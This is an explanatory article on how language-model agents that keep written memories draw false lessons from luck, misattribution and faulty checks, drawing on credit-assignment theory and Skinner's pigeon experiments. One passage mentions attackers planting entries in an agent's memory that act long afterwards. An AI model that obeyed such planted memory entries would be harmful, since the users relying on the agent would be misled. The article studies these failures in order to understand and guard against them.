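# Superstitious lessons: how language-model agents draw false rules from lucky successes and misread failures

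## How agents write lessons, and how a lesson can be false

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by taking actions like opening web pages, running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some agents write down a piece of advice when a task ends and read it before later tasks. This often helps, but the advice can be false. An agent that succeeded by luck may credit its method, and an agent that failed for one reason may write down another. False advice of this kind, called a superstitious lesson, stays on file for later tasks.

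### Learning without changing the model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Picking tokens one after another produces new text. The output depends on the input text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A developer turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model generates an action from the task description, ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model generates its next action from the longer text. An episode, or run, is one attempt at a task, from first action to final outcome. A trajectory is the record of the agent's observations, its actions and their results.

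According to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an agent usually loses its record of what it observed, trusted or gave up on when an episode ends, and it starts the next task with the same weights and an empty context. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that on Monday retries the same fix that crashed the build on Friday.

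A developer could in principle train the model further on the agent's experience. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that such training takes a lot of computing and often a lot of data, that it can damage the model's general abilities, and that the owners of the strongest models do not release the weights. Written advice takes only a few lines of text. A lesson is a piece of advice that an agent writes from one or more episodes for use in later ones. The memory store is the saved collection of lessons that the agent reads or searches before or during a task.

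Du puts the arrangement into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and uses the operation $\mathcal{R}$ to read the relevant part of its memory $M_t$. The model $\pi_\theta$ then picks an action $a_t$ based on the input, the retrieved memory and the agent's goals $g_t$. The operation $\mathcal{U}$ updates the memory using the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. If the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, the agent learns only through changes to $M$. The memory influences the agent's actions, which in turn affect later updates to the memory, so one bad entry can corrupt it for many steps, as Du warns.

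### Retrying with a written reflection

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the idea, divides the work among three roles. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory. The evaluator scores the trajectory, often as just pass or fail. After a fail, a language model in the third role reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a short paragraph on what went wrong and what to do instead. That paragraph goes into memory, the environment resets, and the actor retries the task with the paragraph in its context. The loop repeats until an attempt passes or the retries run out. The memory holds only the last one to three reflections because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text.

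An agent that receives only binary feedback, a pass or a fail, has to work out which steps were right or wrong. This is an example of the credit assignment problem, which is to determine how much each earlier action contributed to a later outcome. The model tries to solve it by reading the log and proposing an explanation in its written reflection.

The source of the score depended on the task. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the known answer. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Shinn and colleagues used the rule of thumb that an attempt had gone wrong if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it took more than 30 actions. For programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and ran them.

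With reflections, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of retries, while an agent that retried without them stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. On the Wikipedia questions, reflections added 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its previous attempt. A reflection could contribute to these results even if its diagnosis was wrong, as long as the next attempt went better.

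Still, a false reflection doesn't last long in this loop. It applies to one task, the next attempt tests it in some way, and newer reflections soon replace it.

### Carrying advice from one task to the next

ExpeL, also from 2023, removed that restriction. Its agent gathers experience with the Reflexion loop, retrying each training task up to a fixed number of times and saving every trajectory. A language model then goes through the trajectories in portions. Each portion is either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, which the model contrasts, or a handful of successes at different tasks, in which it looks for common good practice. With each portion, the model also receives the current list of insights (ExpeL's word for lessons), and it may add a new insight or edit, agree with, or disagree with an existing one.

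Each insight carries a vote count that starts at two. The count rises by one whenever the model agrees with the insight or edits it, and falls by one whenever the model disagrees. The program removes the insight when the count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues recognized early that even a successful trajectory can be a poor example and produce misleading insights, and they introduced the count as a fairly mild remedy.

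An admission rule is the test that a candidate lesson must pass before later episodes may use it. A confirmation is an observation, from an episode other than the lesson's source, that agrees with what the lesson predicts. ExpeL's admission rule is lenient, because a candidate only has to keep its count above zero until the training material runs out. An insight that no later portion touches keeps its two points and gets through with no confirmation. A vote to agree isn't a confirmation, because the prompt tells the model to agree when a rule is strongly relevant to the task, and a rule can be relevant without having predicted anything. The count also rises when the model edits a rule, even though the content has just changed, and it can fall when the model votes against a good rule for duplicating another.

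After training, the agent reads the whole list before each new task, together with a few successful trajectories from similar tasks, and gets one attempt. It succeeded on 59% of ALFWorld tasks, against 40% for the same kind of agent without the learned material, and on 39% of the Wikipedia questions, against 28%. When Zhao and colleagues also used the agent's own Reflexion-style reflections to extract insights, the 39% fell to 29%, which erased nearly all of the gain. They suspect that some reflections described things that had not happened and so misled the model that wrote the insights. They did not check the reflections one by one, but the size of the drop suggests that the raw trajectories were safer to learn from than the agent's explanations of them.

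Zhao and colleagues also used only deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result. These environments include nothing like a server that times out one day in twenty. An agent could still be lucky, for instance by finding the pan in the first cupboard it opened.

### One instruction for successes, another for failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate training stage. Its agent works through a stream of tasks with no answer key and writes lessons as it goes. Before each task, a search finds the most similar past task (only one, by default) and adds its lessons to the agent's prompt. After the task, the same language model reads the trajectory and judges it a success or a failure.

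The model's next instruction depends on the verdict. After a success, the model is told to analyse why the attempt worked and to state strategies that would carry over to other tasks. After a failure, it is told to reflect on the causes and to state lessons that would prevent a repeat (or, in the released wording, to state recovery procedures). Either way it writes at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. All of them go into the store, so ReasoningBank has no admission rule in the sense used above. Ouyang and colleagues also left out pruning on purpose, so that any gain would come from the content of the lessons and not from how the store was managed.

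Memory raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites modeled on real ones. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. When the agent read the lessons of four past tasks instead of one, the shopping rate fell to 44.4%, still above the 39.0% without memory. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that conflicts or noise among the entries caused the drop.

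On those same shopping tasks the judge was right 72.7% of the time, so more than a quarter of its verdicts would send a trajectory to the wrong instruction. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating judges of different accuracy. The success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy, though it was highest with a perfect judge, and they conclude that the method is robust to such noise. That seems fair for the average benchmark score, but the score doesn't show how many of the stored lessons were false, since a store can help on balance while containing many false ones.

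Sorting by outcome has another problem that even a perfect judge would not fix. Each instruction is written as if the outcome had a cause worth recording. Neither of the released instructions gives the model the option to answer that nothing about the task needs to change. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reused both in an experiment and added a variant with a sentence that allows this answer.

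Commercial products now keep similar notes. Anthropic's current documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes an "auto memory" that is on by default in local sessions. Claude saves the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, approaches the user has confirmed, facts about ongoing work, and pointers to outside information. An index of these notes loads at the start of every conversation, and the files stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Memories*, its coding agent Codex can carry preferences, recurring workflows and "known pitfalls" from earlier conversations into later ones. The feature was off by default as of May 2026. A note about a pitfall is close to a lesson in the sense used here. Much of what Claude Code saves is less like a lesson, because it comes from what the user said and Claude doesn't save debugging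 fixes.

### Five origins of a superstitious lesson

A superstitious lesson is a stored lesson that credits or blames something that did not cause the outcome, or whose effect the evidence does not show. The second part of the definition covers advice that nobody has tried. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines memories produced by ReasoningBank's method and finds repeated advice to use an API, an interface through which programs communicate with a website directly. The agents could work only through a browser, so no episode could have shown that the API would help.

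Whether evidence shows that an action or lesson had an effect depends on the baseline, which is the result expected without it. If a job already goes smoothly on 19 days out of 20, one smooth day after a new lesson is hardly evidence for the lesson.

Five things can produce a superstitious lesson. One office task illustrates them all. Every Friday, an agent exports the week's sales figures and emails them to a firm's managers.

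A lucky success is a good outcome that follows a poor decision by chance. For example, an agent might skip its usual check of the totals, find that they happen to be right that week, and write that the check is a waste of time.

A chance failure is a bad outcome that follows a sound decision by chance. For example, the agent uses the firm's most reliable export tool, the export fails because the network drops out for a minute, and the agent writes that later runs should avoid the tool. A decision is sound if it was right given what the agent could know at the time. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a good decision means choosing the tool with the better record, whatever happens afterwards. Even if no one makes a mistake, a tool that works 95% of the time and is used every Friday will fail two or three times a year. An agent that writes a lesson after every failure will record advice against its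 best tool each time.

Sometimes an agent makes a mistake but blames something else in its lesson. This is misattribution, which means naming the wrong step, condition or decision as the cause of an outcome. For example, an email bounces because the agent mistyped the address, and the agent writes that the mail server rejects spreadsheets.

Shinn and colleagues illustrate Reflexion working well with what looks like a real case of a false lesson. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood. It then went to look for the lamp at desk 2, which had none, and twice tried to switch one on there. In its reflection, it correctly recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, but it also wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. The log does not support that rule, because the agent's mistake was going to the wrong desk.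 On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded, using the same order it had blamed for the failure. Shinn and colleagues describe the episode as inefficient planning that the agent recognised and corrected. A memory store that kept the whole reflection because the second attempt succeeded would keep the false rule along with the lamp's correct location.

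An agent can also write a false lesson about a task it did correctly. Suppose every manager receives the sales report, but a checking program looks for it in the wrong folder and returns a fail. The agent then writes that it must send each report twice. False failures like this were common in Reflexion's programming experiments, where the agent graded itself with its own tests. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 40% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct. On a similar set called MBPP, it was 59%. Shinn and colleagues considered this less harmful than passing a wrong program, because an agent may notice that the test is at fault and leave the program alone, whereas a wrong program that passes is submitted as the answer. That hope is reasonable when the agent can look at the test again, but less so when it reads only the lesson, weeks later. In a related trial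 on 50 hard Rust problems, an agent that had to reflect without any tests solved 52%, while a model that did not reflect solved 60%. Shinn and colleagues attributed the loss to harmful edits by an agent that could not tell whether its program was already right.

ReasoningBank can also store a false lesson when its judge marks a success as a failure. If the judge instead marks a failure as a success, ReasoningBank stores a strategy as having worked when it didn't.

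Finally, an agent can write a false lesson by stating a true observation too broadly. For example, one manager asks for a PDF because she reads the report on her phone, and the agent writes that every document for everyone must be a PDF. The systems' own instructions encourage this error. ExpeL's prompt requires rules to be general and high-level and forbids any mention of the trials behind them. ReasoningBank's instructions likewise require insights that do not depend on a particular website or query. A rule about one page of one shop would be of little use elsewhere, but removing the circumstances from a lesson makes it harder to tell where the lesson stops applying. ReasoningBank stores the original trajectory beside the lessons, but the later agent sees only each lesson's title and content.

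A single lesson can have more than one of these origins. An agent that mistypes an email address and concludes that it should never attach a spreadsheet to any email has both blamed the wrong thing and overgeneralised. It is still useful to distinguish the origins, because each requires different evidence to detect. Luck can be detected only over repeated runs. A careful reader can often find a misattribution in the log of the run that produced it, as with the desk lamp. Recognising that a supposed failure never happened requires a better check of the outcome, and recognising that a rule is too broad requires tasks unlike the one it came from.

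### Lessons that expired and lessons that someone planted

Some wrong lessons in a memory store are outdated rather than superstitious. "The sales figures are on drive F" may have been true when the agent wrote it and for a year afterward, until the IT department moved the figures.

Vendors have built guards against this. GitHub (2026) prompts its Copilot agent to check whether the code cited in a memory still supports it before applying the memory. According to the product's documentation, *Copilot Memory*, the system also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. Checking the cited code suits memories about what a file contains. It helps much less with a claim like "the upload only works on the second try", which may have been false from the start and has no line of code to check. If the system accepts such a claim anyway and agents keep using it, the system may never delete it.

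Attackers plant other false lessons. An outsider who can get text in front of an agent may be able to add an entry to its memory, and Ding and colleagues point out that the entry can take effect long after the attacker has left. Nakayashiki distinguishes these planted lessons from superstitious ones, which need no attacker because the agent writes them from a genuine log. Checking who wrote an entry therefore helps against planted lessons but not superstitious ones. Nakayashiki also mentions an intermediate case, in which an attacker can feed an agent experiences that are each correct but chosen so that the agent will draw too broad a rule from them. The agent then makes the same error it might have made after an ordinary run of tasks.

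## What learning theory says about judging by one outcome

The credit assignment problem predates language-model agents by decades. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, raised it for learning machines in general. A chess program makes a huge number of decisions in a game but receives only a win, a loss or a draw at the end. Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a win among those decisions. Each of a million decisions could get a millionth of the credit, but he thought this worked only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines built this way were weak problem solvers. He also quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that the result of a whole game carries enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available.

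Minsky gave a learning program by Richard Friedberg as an example of failure. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple computer, ran each one, and after a success made each of its instructions more likely to appear again. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought the problem was credit assignment. A program works because groups of instructions work together, but Friedberg's method rewarded each instruction individually for being present in a successful program.

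### Credit over time and credit among components

Later work on the problem mostly belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* divides the problem in two. Temporal credit assignment, the subject of Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), means working out which earlier action led to a later outcome. Structural credit assignment means working out which component of the learner deserves the credit. In a neural network, the components are the individual weights. An agent with a memory store faces both problems, because each lesson in its prompt is also a component. If it reads three lessons and then succeeds, the success alone is equally good evidence for all three.

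The usual measure of how well things went after a given step is the discounted return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent with binary feedback gets no reward until the last step, where it gets 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If $\gamma$ is 1, every action in a successful episode has a return of 1, whether it helped, had no effect or nearly ruined the task.

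Comparing average returns helps to separate these cases. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The value $V(s)$ is the average return from $s$ onward under that policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the policy. The advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better the action is than what the agent usually does in that situation.

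An agent can estimate values by waiting for the end of each episode and comparing its prediction with the result. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proposed comparing each prediction with the next one instead:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If an agent puts its chance of success at 70% before a step and 40% after it, the error $\delta_t$ is −0.3 (taking $\gamma$ as 1), and the agent can learn from the drop before it knows the final result. An eligibility trace then passes the error back to earlier situations:

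$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\, \delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

The trace $e_t(s)$ rises by one when the agent is in situation $s$, then fades at a rate set by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls the size of each correction. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9$, a situation ten steps back receives 35% of the correction.

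Such a trace uses recency as a stand-in for cause. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes this as reasonable but only a rule of thumb. Suppose the agent that emails the weekly sales report mistypes an address at step 2, and the email bounces at step 40. By then the trace for step 2 has faded to about 2%, so nearly all the blame falls on the steps just before the bounce. This error tends to average out over many episodes, because the same harmless late steps also occur in runs that go well, but a single episode can't correct it.

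### Why a single return is noisy and what a baseline repairs

Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through values and adjust the policy directly. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $J$ for its average return, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in $\theta$ that makes the chosen action more likely. The method multiplies it by the return $G_t$ minus a baseline $b(s_t)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many episodes. If $b$ is zero and rewards are never negative, every action that precedes a reward becomes more likely. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call this crediting *post hoc ergo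 propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". The resulting estimate is right on average but varies widely between episodes, so the agent needs a great many of them.

Subtracting a baseline reduces the scatter. It leaves the average unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and so their changes add up to zero:

$$\sum_a b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

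The usual choice is $V(s)$, the return that the agent could have expected anyway.

A small case shows how much this helps. Suppose the sales agent can export its figures with tool A, which works 80% of the time, or tool B, which works 60% of the time, and picks each equally often. Its expected success rate is 70%. One number controls the choice, and raising it makes A more likely. With the standard logistic form, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is +½ when the agent picks A and −½ when it picks B. The possible updates from one episode are:

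| Episode | How often | Update without a baseline | Update with a baseline of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works | 40% | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| A fails | 10% | 0 | −0.35 |
| B works | 30% | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| B fails | 20% | 0 | +0.35 |

Both columns average +0.05, a slight push toward A, the better tool. Without the baseline, the agent learns nothing from failures and treats every success as a reason to use the same tool again. The baseline cuts the variance of the update to less than a third, but the standard deviation is still more than four times the average push, and 40% of single episodes move the agent toward the worse tool. The agent therefore still has to average over episodes, though it needs fewer of them than it would without the baseline.

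*Skill or luck* is a fair name for what remains. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) opens with two people who each buy a lottery ticket with their favourite numbers, one of whom wins. It then splits a return into a part that the agent caused and a part outside its control. In the symbols used here,

$$G_0 = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \underbrace{\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)}_{\text{skill}} + \sum_t \gamma^t \underbrace{\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

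If the sales agent picks tool B and it works, the result is a lucky success. The return of 1 is the sum of 0.7 expected before the choice, −0.1 for choosing the worse tool, and +0.4 from luck. If the agent picks tool A and the export fails, the result is a chance failure. The return of 0 is the sum of the same 0.7, +0.1 for choosing the better tool, and −0.8 from bad luck. The agent observes only the total return. To split it into these parts, the agent needs $Q$ and $V$, which are averages over many runs.

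Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often build the baseline from a group of attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, describes the most familiar version, GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If all the attempts succeed, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them, which is appropriate when success was never in doubt. But the group average can't show which step mattered, because every token in an attempt gets the same score. In one set-up that Zhang cites, coding agents took about 64 turns per task. If an attempt that long scores below average, a bad tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions after it.

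### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

An ordinary baseline uses only what the agent knew before it acted. Mesnard and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a football game. Alice joins a game with children she has never met and plays rather badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. Alice did not know how good Megan was, so before the game she would have put her team's chances at 50%. Measured against that baseline, the win is better than expected, so it reinforces everything Alice did, including her mistakes.

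After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. Mesnard and colleagues include such later information, written $\Phi_t$, in the baseline, so the credit for an action becomes $G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$. A team with Megan in it was likely to win anyway, so Alice's credit falls to nearly zero. Given the situation, $\Phi_t$ must be independent of the agent's action, since otherwise the baseline could absorb the effect the agent wants to measure. The sales agent could use a status page showing that the whole network was down, provided its choice of tool did not affect the network. It could not use the fact that the export produced an empty file, because the tool may have caused that. When the condition holds, the estimate is still right on average, and its variance is no higher than with the ordinary baseline.

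Harutyunyan and colleagues turn the question around and ask how likely each action was, given the outcome that followed. If $h(a \mid s, z)$ is the probability that the agent had taken action $a$ in situation $s$, among episodes that ended with return $z$, the credit for the action is

$$c(a \mid s, z) = 1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, z)}$$

An action that is as common before this outcome as it is in general gets zero credit. In the export example, the agent picks tool B half the time, but B accounts for only 43% of successes. A lucky success with B, the worse tool, therefore gets a credit of $1 - 0.5/0.43$, or about −0.17, even though the export worked. The 43% is an estimate of $h$ from a record of many earlier episodes, and an agent that has seen only a single success has no such estimate.

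Even with many episodes, these estimators can confuse skill with luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) tested them on a simple task in which the first action sends the agent down one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines the reward, with one choice always earning 1 and the other always earning 0. On the luck branch, the reward is a coin toss whatever the agent does last. An agent that acts at random is rewarded half the time on both branches, so a comparison of averages gives the two first actions the same credit. None of the prominent existing methods, including hindsight credit, assigned all the credit correctly. Several credited the last action on the luck branch, which had no effect on the reward.

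As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose working out what would have happened in this particular run if the agent had acted differently. Their method replaces some actions with those a baseline policy would have chosen. It keeps the observed events wherever the altered run still matches the original and simulates new ones elsewhere. It repeats this for different combinations of actions and credits each action with its average contribution, known in game theory as its Shapley value. This gave the right credit on both branches. But the method needs a way to simulate the altered runs, using either a model of the environment or the environment itself, and an agent working on live websites rarely has one.

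One shortcut is to ask a language model to imagine the altered runs. Zhang describes HCAPO, a method in which a model reads a finished trajectory and generates alternatives for each turn. This closely resembles asking an agent to reflect on what it should have done. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from causal contribution. The method estimates the difference an action would make according to the model, which may not match the difference it would make in the environment.

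Zhang also proves that logs alone can't always answer the question. Suppose a server has a hidden switch that is on half the time. Some other factor, also missing from the logs, makes the agent use tool A when the switch is on and tool B when it is off, and every run succeeds. Perhaps A works in either position and B would have failed with the switch on, which makes A the better tool. Or B works in either position and A would have failed with the switch off, which makes B better. Both possibilities produce the same logs, so neither collecting more logs nor reading them more carefully can show which tool is better. To find out, one can restore the environment to its state just before the step, try both actions under the same conditions and compare the average results. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, only 10 had a mechanism meant to deal with this kind of hidden information.

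### A written reflection as an estimator

Shinn and colleagues call the reflections in *Reflexion* a "semantic" gradient signal because they point the agent toward improvement, but acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how reflections differ from gradients.

A reflection usually draws on one trajectory. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning often has to assign credit from a single trajectory too, although ideally it would account for how the run might have gone under other chance events. But a policy-gradient method changes the policy only slightly after each batch of episodes, so an update in the wrong direction does little harm and later episodes tend to cancel it. A written lesson applies at full strength the next time the agent reads it. If a later run produces the opposite lesson, both stay in the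 store as unqualified instructions unless some other process removes one, rather than averaging out to a mild preference.

Most reflections also lack a baseline. ReasoningBank's agent writes up a success in the same way whether it succeeds at the task nearly every time or once in fifty attempts. ExpeL does better by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, which at least provides a second result. But an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and never changes its method will fail its first attempt and succeed on its second in 24% of tasks. Comparing those attempts could lead it to credit the success to something it did better the second time, even though the difference was chance.

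A single outcome also carries too little information to identify one cause among many. A pass or a fail provides at most one bit, and picking out one turn from 64 takes six. The language model has to get the rest from the log and its sense of which explanations are plausible. That sense is informative, but the outcome is not a test of it, because a log may contain a dozen plausible causes that all fit the same failure.

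This comparison leaves out the main advantage of written reflection. A language model starts with a lot of causal knowledge, including how mail servers and file permissions work, while the estimators described so far start with none. It can also read error messages, which a scalar reward discards. Suppose a failed email has twenty possible explanations, one of them a mistyped address, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If the agent learns only that the email failed, the probability of a mistyped address is 5%. But suppose the server also returns "address not found", a message that follows 90% of mistyped addresses and only 0.5% of the other failures. Reading it once raises that probability to about 90%, without any averaging over episodes. Shinn and colleagues similarly argue that a reflection can name the action that sent the rest of the run wrong and suggest a replacement,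 which a single number can't do.

Minsky doubted that gradual, statistical learning should be central to an intelligent machine. He thought a more intelligent learner should more often be able to draw a definite conclusion from a single experience, for example by rejecting a hypothesis. He made an exception for truly statistical environments, where averaging is unavoidable. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that people find credit assignment easy because they reason about causes, and mention chess masters who go back over key positions after a game. Chess suits that method unusually well because players can see the whole board and the same move always has the same effect.

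Agents work in a mixture of the two conditions. A wrong password is a definite cause that one message can reveal. But Zhang's list of problems agents encounter also includes interfaces that time out or limit requests, web pages that change between visits, and programs whose output varies from run to run. An error message often identifies what broke without showing how often it breaks. "Connection timed out" may accurately explain why tool A failed on Friday, but it is not a reason to switch to tool B. Zhang adds that an action that looks wrong afterwards may have been the best one available given what the agent knew, and that most current methods do not distinguish such actions from mistakes. Successes are even harder to interpret, because programs report errors in detail but rarely explain why something worked.

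So the reply holds for failures with definite causes that show up in the log. It is much weaker for lessons about which method works better overall, where the amount of evidence matters most.

### How much one success should count

Consider an agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks. A useful lesson would raise this to 80%, a useless one would leave it at 60%, and 10% of the lessons the agent comes up with are useful. The agent adopts a new lesson, follows it in one episode and succeeds. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the lesson is useful by multiplying the old odds by how much better a useful lesson predicts the success:

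$$\frac{P(\text{useful} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{useless} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.80}{0.60} \approx 0.148$$

Odds of 0.148 correspond to a probability of about 13%, so the lesson is still probably useless. The success raised the chance that it is useful only slightly, from 10%, because useless lessons precede successes nearly as often as useful ones do.

Each further success multiplies the odds by 4/3, if the episodes are independent and nothing else about the agent changes:

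| Successes in a row | Probability that the lesson is useful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 10 | 66% |

The lesson becomes more likely useful than not only after eight successes without a failure, and after ten there is still a one-in-three chance that it does nothing. A useful lesson succeeds ten times in a row only 11% of the time. Its more typical record is eight successes and two failures. Because each failure halves the odds, the probability that a lesson with that record is useful is just 22%.

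These numbers depend on the starting assumptions. If half of the agent's lessons were useful, one success would bring the probability to 57% and ten in a row would bring it to 95%. A model with good causal knowledge can raise the share of useful lessons by proposing better candidates. A large effect helps even more. Suppose the agent has been failing 99% of the time because it lacks some setting, and the right lesson would bring its success rate to 90%. One success then raises the probability that the lesson is useful from 10% to 91%. But if the agent already succeeds 95% of the time and a useful lesson would raise that to 99%, one success moves the probability only from 10% to 10.4%. Whether a single success is enough evidence therefore depends heavily on the baseline success rate, which the agent usually hasn't measured.

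### Useless lessons that look good

Agents rarely consider only one candidate lesson. Suppose the agent in the 60/80 example writes 100 lessons, of which 10 are useful, and tries each in five episodes. About three of the useful lessons (33% of 10) and seven of the useless ones (8% of 90) will succeed all five times. A developer who looks only at the perfect records will see about ten lessons that seem to work, most of which do nothing. The table's figure of 32% after five successes already accounts for this because it starts from the fact that only one lesson in ten is useful, which the records alone don't show.

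An agent is more likely to be misled when it picks the lesson with the best record from a large number of them. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of its attempts and tries 20 useless lessons ten times each. Each lesson has a 17% chance of at least eight successes, which is the average for a useful lesson that raises the success rate to 80%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is 97%. An agent that keeps the best performer will therefore nearly always find a lesson that appears to raise its success rate from 60% to at least 80%, even when none of them had any effect.

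The same thing happens when an agent looks for causes in a handful of logs, although the candidates there are harder to count. Suppose an agent compares five past episodes, some successful and some not, and the logs record 100 details irrelevant to the outcome, such as whether it opened the calendar first or whether the file name had a space in it. If each detail independently has an even chance of appearing in any episode, the chance that it appears in every success and no failure is 1 in 32, so about three of the 100 will fit perfectly by luck. A language model may discard a coincidence about file names as implausible, which shortens the list, but it has no similar reason to discard a plausible coincidence. If the agent writes down one cause without recording how many others would have fit as well, a later reader can't tell how wide the search was.

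New episodes can correct for the search if the agent chooses the lesson before running them. A useless lesson that ranked first with eight successes in ten episodes still has an underlying success rate of 60%, so it has only a 17% chance of at least eight successes in the next ten.

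## Superstitious conditioning in animals and people

Psychologists studied lessons drawn from coincidence long before language-model agents existed. They took the word "superstitious" from a short paper, *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (Skinner, 1948). Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75% of their normal weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

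Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed a habit so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise around the cage, two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. A third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. The other two birds developed no clear habit.

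Skinner explained the habits by operant conditioning, in which the consequences of an action make it more or less frequent. A consequence that makes an action more frequent is called a reinforcement. In his account, the bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food arrives, which strengthens the habit. The intervals must be short, because over a long wait the bird repeats the action many times without getting food, and the habit weakens. A one-minute interval was much less effective than a 15-second one at starting a habit, but Skinner could lengthen the interval to two minutes once a habit was established.

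Skinner fed one bird once a minute, and over many hours a sharp movement of its head drifted into a hop from the right foot to the left. When he stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly quit, a weakening that psychologists call extinction. The hop came back when he resumed the food. After a second extinction, resuming the food produced a different habit, walking about the cage, and the hop never reappeared. Skinner took the variety of habits as evidence that they arose by chance, and compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

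### What the birds did just before the food came

Other laboratories soon repeated the demonstration, but for two decades few people examined it closely. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) recorded what the birds did second by second. Four pigeons received free food 64 times a day for 72 to 137 daily sessions, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Simmelhag watched each bird and pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of behavior.

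The behavior fell into two classes. Soon after eating, the birds did things such as turning, flapping or pecking the floor, and these differed a good deal from bird to bird. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one activity and kept it up until the food arrived. In all four birds, that activity was eventually pecking the wall that held the feeder. Chance is a poor explanation for all four developing the same habit, though it could explain one bird doing so.

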